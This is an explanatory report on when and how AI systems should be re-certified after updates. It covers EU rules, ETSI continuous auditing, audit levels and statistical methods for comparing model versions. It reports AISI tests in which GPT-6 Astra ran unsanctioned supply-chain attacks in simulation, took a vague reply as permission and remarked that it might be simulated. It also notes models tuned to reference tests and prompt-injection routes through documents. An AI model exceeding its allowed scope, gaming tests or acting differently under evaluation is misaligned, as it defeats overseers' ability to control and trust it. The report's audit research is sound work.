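For the bank's chatbot, ε might be questions like those that customers asked last year, and δ would be fifty wrong answers in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. Levy and Perl want the assessor to calculate an upper bound on the true failure rate and compare that bound with δ. If the chatbot gives ten wrong answers in a test of 10,000 questions, the upper bound is about 17 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence, and the chatbot keeps its certificate. If it gives forty, the bound is about 52 and the chatbot fails, even though forty is below the limit of fifty. To pass, it could give no more than 38 wrong answers.

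Levy and Perl demonstrate their method on an automatic braking system. The method estimates ordinary failures, not the success of deliberate attacks, and they concede that one of its statistical assumptions does not hold in every domain. The idea of a fixed limit doesn't depend on their calculation, though, and its great strength is that it applies whether the failures come from new weights, a new prompt or new customers.

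It is circular as a rule for when to retest, because the assessor has to run the test to find out whether a change is material enough to require it. This is practical if the test is quick and automatic, like the bank's 10,000 questions, but not if the assessment takes experts several weeks. A workable scheme therefore needs a quicker signal to show when to run the full test.

### Three triggers with different duties

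Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the single distinction between material and immaterial changes with three triggers, each with its own duty.

The capability trigger applies when an update moves a model's benchmark results beyond a set threshold, significantly changes how often it refuses requests in a fixed safety test, or gives it a new dangerous ability. The developer must then fully re-evaluate the model under the AI Act's rules for the most capable models. Regulators may also have to reconsider who counts as the provider.

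The drift trigger is more sensitive and leads to a lighter duty. The developer, or somebody else, sends the model a large fixed set of prompts and records a statistical summary of its answers, called a behavioural fingerprint. They could, for instance, convert the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and check whether the distribution has shifted, or count how often the model follows a required format. If the fingerprint changes by more than a calibrated threshold, the developer must update its documentation.

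The component trigger applies whenever the developer changes a component that Abraham and Bucknall place in the system layer, such as the system prompt, a filter or tool access. It requires no measurement. The developer must record the change and disclose it within a fixed period.

The advantage of this design is that a spelling correction in a system prompt needs only a one-line log entry, while a new ability to help with cyberattacks requires a full re-evaluation. Abraham and Bucknall give no numerical thresholds that they would defend, and they acknowledge that somebody has to judge which behaviours matter. Thresholds would be hard to choose because small changes in wording can alter test results. Levy and Perl cite research in which such changes made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 per cent. Whether an updated system crosses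 a 3 per cent threshold on refusals could therefore depend more on the phrasing of the test than on the update.

### How aviation treats changed software tools

Companies that write aircraft software use other programs, called tools, to produce or check their code. If engineers rely on a tool's output without checking it, the tool needs its own qualification. The DO-330 standard governs when that qualification lapses, and *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) sets out the standard's rules.

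A company can reuse a tool without requalifying it if the tool, its requirements and its working environment are all unchanged. If only the environment has changed, the qualification still holds if the company shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, the company must requalify it, and an impact analysis determines which of the old evidence is still valid and which the company must renew.

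The test is whether a change of any size alters the relationship between the tool's output and the objectives of the certification. Even a one-line edit can do that. Aviation also places the burden of proof differently from most AI rules. The qualification lapses unless the company shows that it still holds, whereas a provider under the AI Act keeps its old assessment unless a change turns out to be substantial. Zietsman says that no current AI rule imposes a comparable burden. He is promoting his own framework for documents such as system prompts, and the FDA's plans are close to a counterexample, but the contrast is broadly fair.

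AI developers could adopt only part of this arrangement. The impact analysis saves work in aviation because engineers can trace each piece of code to the requirement it serves, which tells them which tests an edit affects. Nobody can trace a language model's weights in this way, so an assessor often cannot say which old results are safe to keep after a model is retrained. The analysis is more practical for the parts around the model, such as a filter or a tool, because an engineer can at least list what the new part can reach. The burden of proof could transfer to AI without technical difficulty.

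### Five changes to one chatbot

Suppose the bank's chatbot also screens loan applicants, which makes it high-risk in Europe, and none of the following changes was foreseen in its original assessment. The bank rewrites the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier. The hosting company starts storing the weights at lower numerical precision. The bank removes a filter that blocks answers containing personal data. It gives the chatbot a tool for looking up accounts. The developer makes twenty small updates, each adding three wrong answers per 10,000, below the threshold of five for a single update.

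The table shows which definitions would cover each change. The Californian, FDA and aviation rules are included as analogies, because a bank's chatbot is not a frontier model, a medical device or an aviation tool. The last row uses the bank's existing limit of fifty wrong answers about fees.

| Definition | New system prompt | Lower precision | Safety filter removed | New tool | Twenty small updates |
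|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's compute threshold | No | No | No | No | No |
| EU "substantial modification" | If compliance changes | If compliance changes | Probably | Probably | Not one by one |
| California's SB 53 | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides | Developer decides |
| FDA rules on changed devices | If safety could suffer | If safety could suffer | Probably | Probably | Yes, once they add up |
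| Capability trigger | If scores or refusals shift | If scores or refusals shift | Probably | If a new danger appears | Depends on the baseline |
| Drift trigger | Probably | If answers shift enough | If the prompts reach the filter | If the prompts use the tool | Depends on the baseline |
| Component trigger | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Only for listed components |
| Aviation tool rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
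| Fixed limit on wrong answers | If errors pass the limit | If errors pass the limit | No | No | Yes, once over the limit |

A "yes" means a log entry in the component row, a report in the Californian row, and a new assessment in the European row.

Most of the definitions do not cover lowering a model's numerical precision, because it involves no training and no new purpose. The component trigger does not cover it either, because Abraham and Bucknall class it as a change to the model. They could fix this by adding precision to their list of components, since the hosting company Together AI already discloses it.

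The fixed limit also fails for the removed filter and the new tool, but for a different reason. The bank's test counts wrong answers about fees, so it would not count a chatbot revealing another customer's balance. CERRE includes both safeguards and external tools among the changes that may affect compliance. A list of components therefore usefully supplements a behavioural test, because it points to risks that the test does not measure.

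Only the aviation rules cover all five changes, because they treat every change as a possible problem. That suits a tool that rarely changes. But if a model like DeepSeek's had to be fully requalified after every release and every edit to a prompt or filter, assessors would have little time for anything else. A less demanding version would keep the burden of proof on the developer but let them meet it quickly for minor changes, for instance by passing an automatic test that the assessor had chosen.

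### Staying just under the threshold

Any fixed threshold gives developers a reason to stay just below it. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this problem in their own proposal, where a provider may optimise its model for the reference tests while its behaviour changes in ways the tests don't measure. A developer could also split one large change into several small ones, move a change to a part of the system that the rule does not list, or call a release a test. CERRE notes that providers often send some users to an updated version to compare it with the old one. The Act leaves it unclear whether this is research, which is largely exempt, or the deployment of a modified system.

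The same thing can happen without any intent to evade the rule. In the example of the twenty updates, the chatbot starts with ten wrong answers in 10,000 and ends with seventy. It passes the limit of fifty at the fourteenth update, though no single update comes near the threshold of five. The developer might not notice any of the steps, because chance alone moves the count by three or four answers between runs of the test.

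The obvious solution is to limit the total change as well as each step, by comparing every new version with the one the assessor certified rather than with its immediate predecessor. The FDA already expects manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version it last cleared, for this reason. CERRE suggests a milder version for the AI Act, in which somebody would periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification. The rest of its advice is more favourable to providers. It wants routine updates to stay outside the rules, because providers who fear a new assessment may delay improving their systems. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series that included CERRE's study, but the concern is reasonable, because a bank that must pay for an assessment before fixing a security flaw may take longer to fix it.

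A cumulative limit also has a weakness, because each new certificate resets it. If the assessor renews the certificate when the chatbot gives forty wrong answers, and later versions have to stay close to forty, the drift can begin again from there. Here, the absolute limit of fifty stops the drift. For a property such as flattery, which has no agreed absolute limit, the assessor would have to keep the first certified version as a permanent reference. The developer would then have to keep that version running, but developers withdraw old versions.

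Abraham and Bucknall's main reply to the objection is to change the tests. Assessors could rotate the questions or give qualified outsiders access to questions the developer never sees. A developer that doesn't know the next test has less to gain from tuning its model to the last one. Abraham and Bucknall expect this to reduce the problem, not remove it. But a drop in the score after a change of questions may only mean that the new questions are harder, so the assessor has to give them to the old version too. Secret questions also make it harder for an honest developer to predict whether an update will need a new certificate, and predictability is one of the main things CERRE wants from the Commission's guidelines.

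All these replies require somebody outside the company to know that an update took place. The bank cannot add up twenty changes it never hears about, and an assessor cannot compare a version the developer has not disclosed. The component trigger therefore matters more than its light duty suggests. A single log entry about a new filter does not lead to a new test, but an assessor who reads twenty such entries has grounds to ask for one.

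## When and how re-certification would take place

A definition of material change establishes which updates matter, but assessors also need to decide when to assess them. A certificate can expire on a fixed date, be reopened after an event such as the release of a new model, or be checked continuously with automatic tests.

### Certificates that expire

Under the EU's AI Act, a certificate from a notified body (an officially designated outside assessor) lasts at most five years for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the European Commission's *Article 44*. The limit is four years for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as recruitment. The provider can ask for extensions of up to the same length, and each requires a re-assessment.

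The notified body can also act before the expiry date. If it finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, it must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate, unless the provider corrects the fault by a deadline the body sets. The body must give reasons for its decision, and the provider can appeal.

The four-year limit on certificates is long for a language model. DeepSeek's alias went through ten releases in nineteen months, and at that pace it would go through about 25 in four years. The limit also applies to few systems, because providers assess most of the listed uses themselves and so never receive a certificate. xAI promises a full risk assessment much more often, at least once a year, but it wrote the promise and carries out the assessment itself.

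A major advantage of an expiry date is that nobody has to detect or report a change to trigger re-certification. The assessor returns anyway, and may find that a system has become less safe even though its provider did not change it.

When audits take place at fixed intervals, the assessor learns nothing between them. If a fault is equally likely to begin on any day, it lasts six months on average before an annual audit can find it, and two years under a four-year certificate. Auditing twice as often halves this delay and doubles the cost. Even monthly audits would probably have missed the code that made Grok produce extremist replies, because it was live for only sixteen hours. A known date also gives the developer time to prepare, which is one argument for surprise audits.

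### Certificates reopened by an event

If a new model, a new tool or a serious incident triggers re-certification, the assessor reviews the system when the risk is most likely to have changed and can leave a stable system alone. Aviation uses such triggers for organisations as well as software tools. Brundage and colleagues note that an approved organisation must apply for an amendment if a change means it no longer meets the requirements.

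This design misses any event that nobody reports, such as a silent update or a series of small changes that each stay below the threshold. It also misses problems that arise without an update, unless the rules count outside events as triggers. For instance, an assessor could reopen every chatbot certificate when somebody publishes a jailbreak that works on many models. The assessor would not need the developers' cooperation, because new jailbreaks often become public.

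The AI Act combines the two designs for the systems that notified bodies certify. A substantial modification requires a new assessment whenever it occurs. The certificate also expires if the provider reports no modification, though only after a long period.

### Continuous assessment under the ETSI standard

Automatic tests can run far more often than an assessor can visit. In January 2026 ETSI (2026), one of three standards organisations that the EU officially recognises, announced TS 104 008, a technical specification for such testing. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) divides the process into six steps, A0 to A5. In one of its worked examples, an invented company has an AI system that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. The danger is that the system will copy names, email addresses or phone numbers into its summaries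 or logs.

In step A0, scoping, the company collects the laws, standards and internal policies that apply to the system. Where they conflict, the law takes priority, then standards, then internal policy. For the support assistant, the result is a single requirement to keep readable personal data out of outputs and logs.

In step A1, which ETSI calls operationalization, the company turns that requirement into something a program can measure. It chooses a metric, the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner finds personal data, and sets a limit of 0.5 per cent. The scanner uses software that recognises names and searches for patterns typical of phone numbers and email addresses. The company also decides how often to measure, here once a week and at every deployment. Customers, regulators or other interested parties review this plan at the start and again only after "significant changes"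 to the system or its requirements, so the problem of defining a material change arises here too.

The remaining steps form a loop. In A2, software gathers the outputs and logs and runs the scan. In A3, it compares the result with the limit and links any failure to the relevant requirement. In A4, it produces a report and updates the system's status. The support assistant scores 0.3 per cent and counts as "conformant". In A5, the company corrects any failure, and the next round of measurement shows whether the correction worked.

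In ETSI's other example, a model that forecasts sales for an online retailer fails its assessment. The model becomes unreliable if customers start behaving differently from those in its training data, so the company measures this difference every day with a standard index and has set a limit of 0.20. One report shows 0.27, after three consecutive days above the limit. The status changes to "non-conformant (temporary)", and the company has eight days to retrain the model on recent data. Deploying the retrained model then starts another assessment, because ETSI requires one whenever a new model goes into service.

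A company can run this cycle on its own or give an outside assessor access to the results. It can also seek certification by sending the evidence continuously to a certification body through a secure connection. ETSI calls the result a "living certificate", which software could renew or revoke as the data come in. The company is liable for the integrity of the evidence and the certification body for the decision. ETSI presents the method as a good way to comply with the AI Act but acknowledges that the Act does not explicitly require it.

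The main weakness is that the company being assessed leads step A1, where it chooses the metrics and limits, and also supplies the evidence. If an outside assessor is involved, it has to verify or formally accept the plan, but the company writes the first draft. In the first example, 0.3 per cent is the share of outputs and log entries in which the scanner found personal data. If the scanner misses half of the cases, the real share is 0.6 per cent, and the system should have failed. ETSI does require companies to identify known sources of uncertainty in their measurements, which an assessor can then question. The choice of limit also matters, because with 100,000 outputs and log entries a month, a system at 0.3 per cent would expose personal data in 300 of them and still be conformant.

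Measuring more often doesn't detect changes in properties that the plan leaves out. For example, a daily scan for phone numbers wouldn't show that the assistant had begun to flatter customers.

Frequent tests also raise false alarms. If a weekly test wrongly fails an unchanged system once in a hundred runs, the chance of at least one false failure in a year is about 41 per cent. Automatically revoking a certificate at the first failure would therefore be unreliable. The assessor could require two or three failures in a row, but a system with a real fault would then keep its certificate for another week or two.

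### Different intervals for different parts

Brundage and colleagues would combine all three designs, checking the parts of a developer's work that change faster more often. Governance, safety culture and the procedures for approving a release change slowly, so auditors would examine them in depth once or twice a year. Each training run, release and incident would prompt its own review. Automatic monitoring would cover what can change from day to day, such as the API's behaviour, its configuration and how people use it.

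Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, come to a similar view about audits by a company's own staff, who report to its board. They rate findings about a model's behaviour as losing their value fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks. Findings about logging and access controls last longer, and findings about who may stop a release last longest. Tests of a model's behaviour are also the most expensive, need the scarcest specialists and delay releases the most. A regime that tested models rarely would save money, but it would be the wrong saving to make because these findings go out of date soonest.

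The depth of an audit matters as well as its frequency. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show how far readers can rely on an audit's conclusions. Their cost estimates are rough.

| Level | Duration | What the auditors can use | What they may still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, some internal information | Differences between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
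| 2, moderate | Several months or more | Deeper access to key systems, test logs, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to models, training data and safety-related messages | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

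At level 1, auditors take most of the company's statements at face value. They might report that they tested a system through its API for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one that customers receive. That check would supply the link that Abraham and Bucknall could not find in any developer's public documents. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

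Level 2 audits are hard to fit between releases. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a four-month audit would end after the next model had arrived. At level 3, auditors instead stay with the company for years and review training runs and releases as they happen. Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 3 might become possible in early 2027 with enough investment, though they also call it very difficult. They consider level 4 infeasible for now and envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

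### Automatic downgrading

An auditor could also use what Brundage and colleagues call live certification, in which a material change automatically causes the certificate to be flagged or downgraded until the auditor completes a review. Each certificate lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the system, and states which changes are material. The developer keeps the record up to date and warns the auditor of planned changes.

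If a bank removed the filter that stops its chatbot from revealing personal data, for example, the chatbot's certificate would be downgraded the same day, even if nobody had proved that the chatbot had become worse. As in aviation, the certificate would not be fully valid again until somebody showed that the chatbot still qualified for it.

Readers would need to know why a certificate had lost its standing, because a bank that treats "not yet reviewed" the same as "failed its tests" will either be alarmed by every update or learn to ignore downgrades. Brundage and colleagues warn auditors against overreacting and acknowledge that there is no agreement on what should trigger re-certification. They also place automatic downgrading at level 3, so the full version depends on monitoring that auditors don't yet have. A simpler version needs only an honestly kept log of changes and someone to read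 it.

### A year with 32 changes

Suppose a developer runs a general-purpose assistant under a certificate that covers the whole deployed system. In one year, the developer releases six new models and makes 26 changes to the system around the model. The deployed system therefore changes about every eleven days, and the model itself about every two months.

During an annual audit that takes three weeks, the system will probably change twice unless the developer freezes it. The auditor examines only one of the year's six models. Customers use that model for about two months of the year and models that no outsider has examined for the other ten. A year later, the auditor tests the combined result of 32 changes, so if the assistant now fails, the auditor can't tell which change is responsible. The test results also won't show a fault that appeared and disappeared between audits.

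Live certification would do no better without sorting the changes. If every change downgraded the certificate and triggered a three-week review, a new change would usually arrive before the auditor had finished reviewing the last one, so the certificate would be under review nearly all year.

The auditor therefore has to sort the changes, and could respond to each in one of three ways. In a full re-test, the auditor repeats all the tests for the certificate, including attacks by experts. In a partial re-test, automatic tests cover the whole certificate, and experts look only at the areas the change could plausibly affect. A logged notice is an entry in a shared record, which the auditor reads later.

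| Change | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Model release with retrained weights | 5 | Full re-test |
| Tool that lets the assistant send emails and buy things | 1 | Full re-test |
| Launch of a version for children | 1 | Full re-test |
| Model release with the same weights at lower precision | 1 | Partial re-test |
| Rewritten system prompt | 3 | Partial re-test |
| Changed safety filter | 2 | Partial re-test |
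| Tool that can only read information | 2 | Partial re-test |
| New rules for routing requests between models | 2 | Partial re-test |
| Spelling or formatting correction in the system prompt | 7 | Logged notice |
| Change to the look of the app | 4 | Logged notice |
| Website added to a list of blocked sites | 4 | Logged notice |

This gives seven full re-tests, ten partial ones and fifteen notices. Another auditor might sort some changes differently. The version for children uses the same model and tools as before, but it needs a full re-test because answers that are acceptable for adults may harm a child. The lower-precision release involves no training, so the automatic tests come first, and a clear shift in their results would trigger a full re-test.

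The developer should not be the only one who decides which changes need re-testing. The code change that xAI blamed for Grok's extremist replies sounds like routine engineering, and could easily have been classed as needing only a logged notice. But it restored old instructions, so it should have been treated like a rewritten system prompt. A partial re-test that included a few extremist posts might well have caught the problem before any user did. An auditor who looks at what reaches the model, whatever the developer calls the change, is less likely to misclassify it.

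### Re-testing only what changed

Re-testing only the changed part saves work, and the EU's general guide to product rules already accepts it. The argument for it is strongest when an engineer can say what the part can affect. For example, a tool that reads a user's calendar can expose appointments, but it can't change how the model answers a medical question unless calendar text enters that conversation. The auditor can therefore concentrate on privacy and on instructions that an attacker hides in a calendar entry.

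The argument fails for retrained weights. Betley and colleagues found that training can change a model's behaviour in areas far from the subject of the training, so all five retrained models in the example need a full re-test, even if the developer describes one as a small improvement in arithmetic.

Changes can also interact. A tool that reads documents and a tool that sends emails may each pass on its own, but with both, the assistant could follow instructions in a malicious document and email private files to a stranger. Something similar happened with OpenAI's GPT-4o update, whose parts each looked beneficial when tested separately. The 26 system changes in the example form 325 possible pairs, far too many to test one by one. But customers use only one combination at a time, so the auditor can cover it with a single test by running every partial re-test on the complete current system.

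A similar problem arises when one company builds on another's model. ETSI allows one assessment to include the results of another, so a bank's software could automatically check whether the model under its chatbot still conforms. The bank then doesn't have to repeat the developer's tests, but it still has to test its own chatbot, because a model, filter and database that each conform may not make a conformant product when combined.

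### Whether audits cost too much

Developers can object that nobody can afford outside audits at this pace. If each of the 32 changes needed a level 1 audit, the audits would cost between $9.6 million and $19.2 million a year, based on estimates from Brundage and colleagues. At three weeks each, they would also take 96 weeks of work, so a single team would fall further behind each year.

With sorting, the seven full re-tests would cost between $2.1 million and $4.2 million. If a partial re-test costs a tenth as much as a full one and takes two working days, the ten partial re-tests would add between $300,000 and $600,000, and one team could do all the work in about 25 weeks. The total would be a quarter of the cost of auditing everything, but still eight times the cost of a single annual audit.

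A leading developer could probably afford that, while a small company with its own model might not. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and reusing equipment to lower the price, but they also think auditors may need more computing power as the risks grow, which could cancel the saving. A company that only builds on another developer's model is more likely to be able to afford re-certification, because one full re-test of the model can serve all of that developer's customers.

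The delay may trouble developers more than the price. Three weeks is about a third of the time between releases in the example, and a competitor without an auditor could release first. The auditor could start earlier, while the developer is still running its own final tests, but only if the developer stops changing the model at that point. Otherwise the auditor will have tested a version that customers never receive.

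### Urgent fixes and provisional approval

A harder objection is that re-certification could make systems less safe by delaying repairs. If OpenAI had needed a three-week audit before withdrawing its flattering version of GPT-4o, people would have received bad advice for another three weeks.

That case is easy because OpenAI was restoring a version it had already used. A rule could let developers return to a previously certified version at any time without a new test. The old evidence would still apply, though it wouldn't cover attacks invented since. The rule would also give developers a reason to keep the last certified version ready to run.

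Many repairs can't work this way. If a jailbreak also affects every earlier version, the developer needs a new fix. Provisional approval would let it release the fix at once, tell the auditor the same day, and have the full assessment afterwards. Existing rules include parts of this idea. Under Article 44, a provider can keep its certificate if it corrects a fault by the notified body's deadline, and ETSI's sales-forecasting company has eight days to retrain its model while its status is temporarily non-conformant. Both deadlines give the company time to repair a known fault. Provisional approval would go further by letting customers use a change before anyone outside the company had tested it.

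The safest candidates are repairs that only restrict what a system can do, such as switching off a tool or blocking a type of request. They can still do harm. For example, a new filter against questions about poisons might also block a parent whose child has just swallowed something. A short automatic test before release would catch the worst mistakes of this kind in minutes or hours. Retraining the model is much riskier because its side effects may appear anywhere. The developer could therefore block the dangerous requests with a filter first and let the auditor test the retrained model in the normal way.

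Models with new abilities should not qualify for review after release. If a model turns out to help with serious cyberattacks, three weeks of public use could cause damage that a later review cannot undo. Models with published weights should not qualify either, because the developer cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded.

Provisional approval would also weaken the auditor's position. By the time of the review, thousands of customers may depend on the new version, and an auditor with doubts may be tempted to let it pass to avoid disrupting their work. A rule can reduce this pressure by making the approval lapse on a set date unless the auditor confirms it. The developer then has to cooperate with the review to keep its product on the market, and the auditor doesn't have to initiate a withdrawal.

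Developers would also be tempted to call ordinary updates urgent. Ten provisional approvals a year, each followed by a three-week review, could leave the assistant without a full certificate for up to thirty weeks. A yearly limit would prevent this, but it might also block an urgent repair once the limit had been reached. It is probably better to let developers use the procedure as often as they need and to publish how often they use it and how many of the changes later passed. A bank could then compare suppliers on both figures.

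## Comparing behaviour across model versions

An auditor who learns that a chatbot runs on a new model still has to find out what the new model does differently. A cross-version audit can show these differences even for properties such as flattery, because comparing two versions doesn't require a pass mark.

Suppose the bank's chatbot also reads complaints and decides whether to pass each one to a member of staff. The developer has released a new model, and before switching to it, the bank wants to know how those decisions would change.

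### Fixing the versions and settings

The auditor first records exactly which two systems the audit compares, identifying each model by a dated snapshot. All nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall surveyed offer dated or numbered names through their APIs, but only two publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases currently point to. A bank that built its chatbot on an alias may have to ask the developer which version its customers have been using.

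The auditor also records the system prompt, the filters, the tools, the randomness setting and how much the model may reason before it answers. If any of these differs between the two runs, the auditor can't tell whether a changed answer comes from the new model or from that difference.

The bank may sometimes want to test each model with different settings, because developers often recommend a new prompt for a new model and customers will get the two together. Testing both models with the old prompt shows the effect of the new weights, while testing each model with its own prompt shows the changes customers will notice. Either comparison is useful as long as the auditor states which one produced each result.

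The auditor should test both versions during the same period. If the auditor compares answers saved in March with answers collected in October, a change the hosting company made to a filter in June will look like an effect of the new model. Alternating between the versions avoids this, but is possible only while the developer still runs the old one.

### Choosing the test battery

The test battery is the fixed set of prompts or tasks that both versions receive. For the bank, it might be 1,000 complaints drawn at random from last year's, plus a separate set from customers who have lost money to fraud. The random sample shows how often decisions change for ordinary customers. It would contain too few fraud cases to show much about them, so the auditor adds more and reports them separately.

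The auditor should avoid choosing prompts based on how one version handled them. Suppose each version fails on a tenth of all possible prompts, and the two sets of failures are unrelated. The old version would then fail every prompt in a test set built from its own failures, while the new version would fail about 10 per cent of them, though neither version is better. This mistake is easy to make because developers naturally add past failures to their tests.

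A set of tests can also be too easy or too hard to show a difference between versions. In December 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported on a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. But GPT-6.2 typically needed 15.4 hours and $168, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6. An auditor who recorded only success rates would have missed this fall of about 60 per cent in both time and cost.

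### Measuring the noise floor

The noise floor is the rate at which an unchanged system's decisions differ between two runs of the same test. To measure it, the auditor gives the old version the same battery twice. If its decisions differ on 12 of the 1,000 complaints, the noise floor is 1.2 per cent. If a new version also differs from the old one on 12 complaints, the comparison shows no sign of a change.

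Some of this noise comes from the randomness with which a model chooses its words, but a little remains even with that randomness switched off. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the make-up of a batch slightly affects how the computer rounds its calculations. *Where Did the Update Go?* (Usama and Qadir, 2026), a preprint on certifying updates, measured this effect on multiple-choice questions. Re-batching alone changed 0.7 per cent of one unchanged model's answers and just under 1 per cent of another's. In nearly all of these cases, the model had given two options almost equal probability.

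The auditor should run the new version twice as well, because it may be noisier than the old one.

Average scores also vary by chance. AISI measured how often successive OpenAI models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1 per cent of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6 per cent. GPT-5.4 had 475 runs. If the others had about as many, chance could easily produce a gap of four points, which is larger than any gap here, so these figures don't show that rule-breaking fell and then rose again.

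### Comparing answers in pairs

Suppose each version decides 900 of the 1,000 complaints correctly. The averages are identical, but the auditor can compare the two versions' decisions on every complaint.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 850 | 50 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 50 |

The new version decides 100 complaints differently. It corrects 50 mistakes and makes 50 new ones. If the corrected mistakes concern late bank statements and the new ones concern fraud, the bank has a problem that average accuracy doesn't show.

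Usama and Qadir found a similar pattern when they trained a model on medical exam questions and compared its answers on other subjects before and after. Its accuracy on those subjects rose by only 1.1 percentage points, but 9.9 per cent of its answers changed. For every 10,000 questions, about 440 wrong answers became right, 330 right answers became wrong, and 220 wrong answers were replaced by different wrong ones.

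Pairing also makes the audit more sensitive. Suppose the new version gets 880 complaints right instead of 900, having corrected 20 mistakes and made 40 new ones. If the auditor had tested each version on a different set of 1,000 complaints, chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in seven audits. With pairs, the auditor can ignore the 940 complaints on which nothing changed. Chance alone would split the other 60 as unevenly as 40 to 20 only about once in 70 audits.

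### Reading the changed answers

The counts don't show what kind of change occurred, so someone has to read the answers. With 100 changed decisions, the auditor can read them all. With several thousand, the auditor can read a random sample, plus every change in the groups where a mistake would do the most harm. It helps to hide which version gave each answer, since readers who expect the new version to be worse may judge it more harshly. For agents, whose transcripts can run to hundreds of steps, AISI has released a free tool called Transect that helps evaluators follow what the agent did and check their interpretation against the transcript.

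Looking at the changed answers can also reveal why they changed. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir taught a model to file science and technology news under business. The model then changed many of its answers on unrelated subjects, and more than 80 per cent of those changes were to option C. Business had always been option C in the training articles, so the model had apparently learned to prefer the letter. When they shuffled the options during training, the share of unrelated answers that changed fell from 21.8 to 7.9 per cent, and the model still learned the filing rule.

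### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI compared OpenAI models by testing whether they would attack other people's software without permission, outside the hard cybersecurity exercise they were working on. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios, ran each scenario five times, and limited each run to 200 turns. Other language models simulated the network and the people on it, so no real system was at risk. The tested models were set to their highest level of reasoning. Language models graded the transcripts, and people checked the grading.

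GPT-6 Astra completed attacks in 29.2 per cent of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent and GPT-5.5 in none, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) also reports. Chance is unlikely to explain the 23-point gap between Astra and Sol. With 450 to 500 runs for each model, it could account for a difference of about five points. Repeated runs of one scenario tend to turn out alike, so an auditor learns less from five of them than from runs of five different scenarios. But even if each scenario counted only once, chance could account for only about eleven points.

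The rates don't describe ordinary use, however. The researchers drew on earlier incidents to design scenarios that were likely to provoke the behaviour. AISI had also switched off OpenAI's cyberattack filters, which would probably have blocked much of the behaviour. The figures are minimums, because some runs ended before the model got past the early stages.

The wording of the instructions greatly affected the results. On the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of bounds in early tests, it completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it completed an attack in 4 of 49. If they had given that sentence to only one version, the effect of the wording could have hidden the effect of the new model.

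The transcripts also showed that, on the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82 per cent of runs, while the two older models never asked. The attack rates did not show this difference. The same automatic reply always told GPT-6 Astra to use its best judgement, and in 44 per cent of runs it treated that as permission. OpenAI or its customers could respond, for instance, by changing the reply to refuse permission by default.

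GPT-6 Astra wrote more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, which may explain part of the increase. The researchers' software sometimes missed these remarks because the new model's reasoning differed from earlier models'. A grading tool that works well on one version may work badly on the next, so the auditor has to check it by hand on both.

Astra did better than Sol in OpenAI's own tests, and the software-security company Socket reports some of the results in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, OpenAI recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol, although Astra searched for login credentials more often. Serious flags were rare in that simulation, at about six in 10,000 tasks for Astra, whereas AISI had chosen situations likely to provoke misbehaviour. An auditor who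 had only one of these sets of tests would have reported one clear trend and missed the other, which is a good reason to publish results by type of behaviour as well as in total.

### Whether two versions are identical

A bank comparing two versions of a model needs separate tests to find out whether they are identical, whether the new one is worse, and whether it changed only where the developer said it would.

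*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes how to check whether a service's answers follow the same distribution as those of a trusted reference version. The auditor collects answers from both, using the same prompts and settings, and tests whether the reference distribution, P, equals the service's distribution, Q. The auditor can't do this by counting how often each possible answer appears, because there are far too many. With a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces and answers fifty pieces long, each prompt has 10<sup>250</sup> possible answers.

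Instead, the auditor measures how similar the answers are, for example by counting the positions at which two texts have the same character. *DiFR* (2025), a later paper on checking AI services, gives the name of the resulting statistic, maximum mean discrepancy. In its squared form, it is

similarity within P + similarity within Q − 2 × similarity between P and Q.

If two answers from the same version match at 60 per cent of positions on average, but answers from different versions match at only 50 per cent, the result is 60 + 60 − (2 × 50) = 20. If the versions are identical, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how far it could differ from zero by chance, the auditor can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and repeat the calculation each time.

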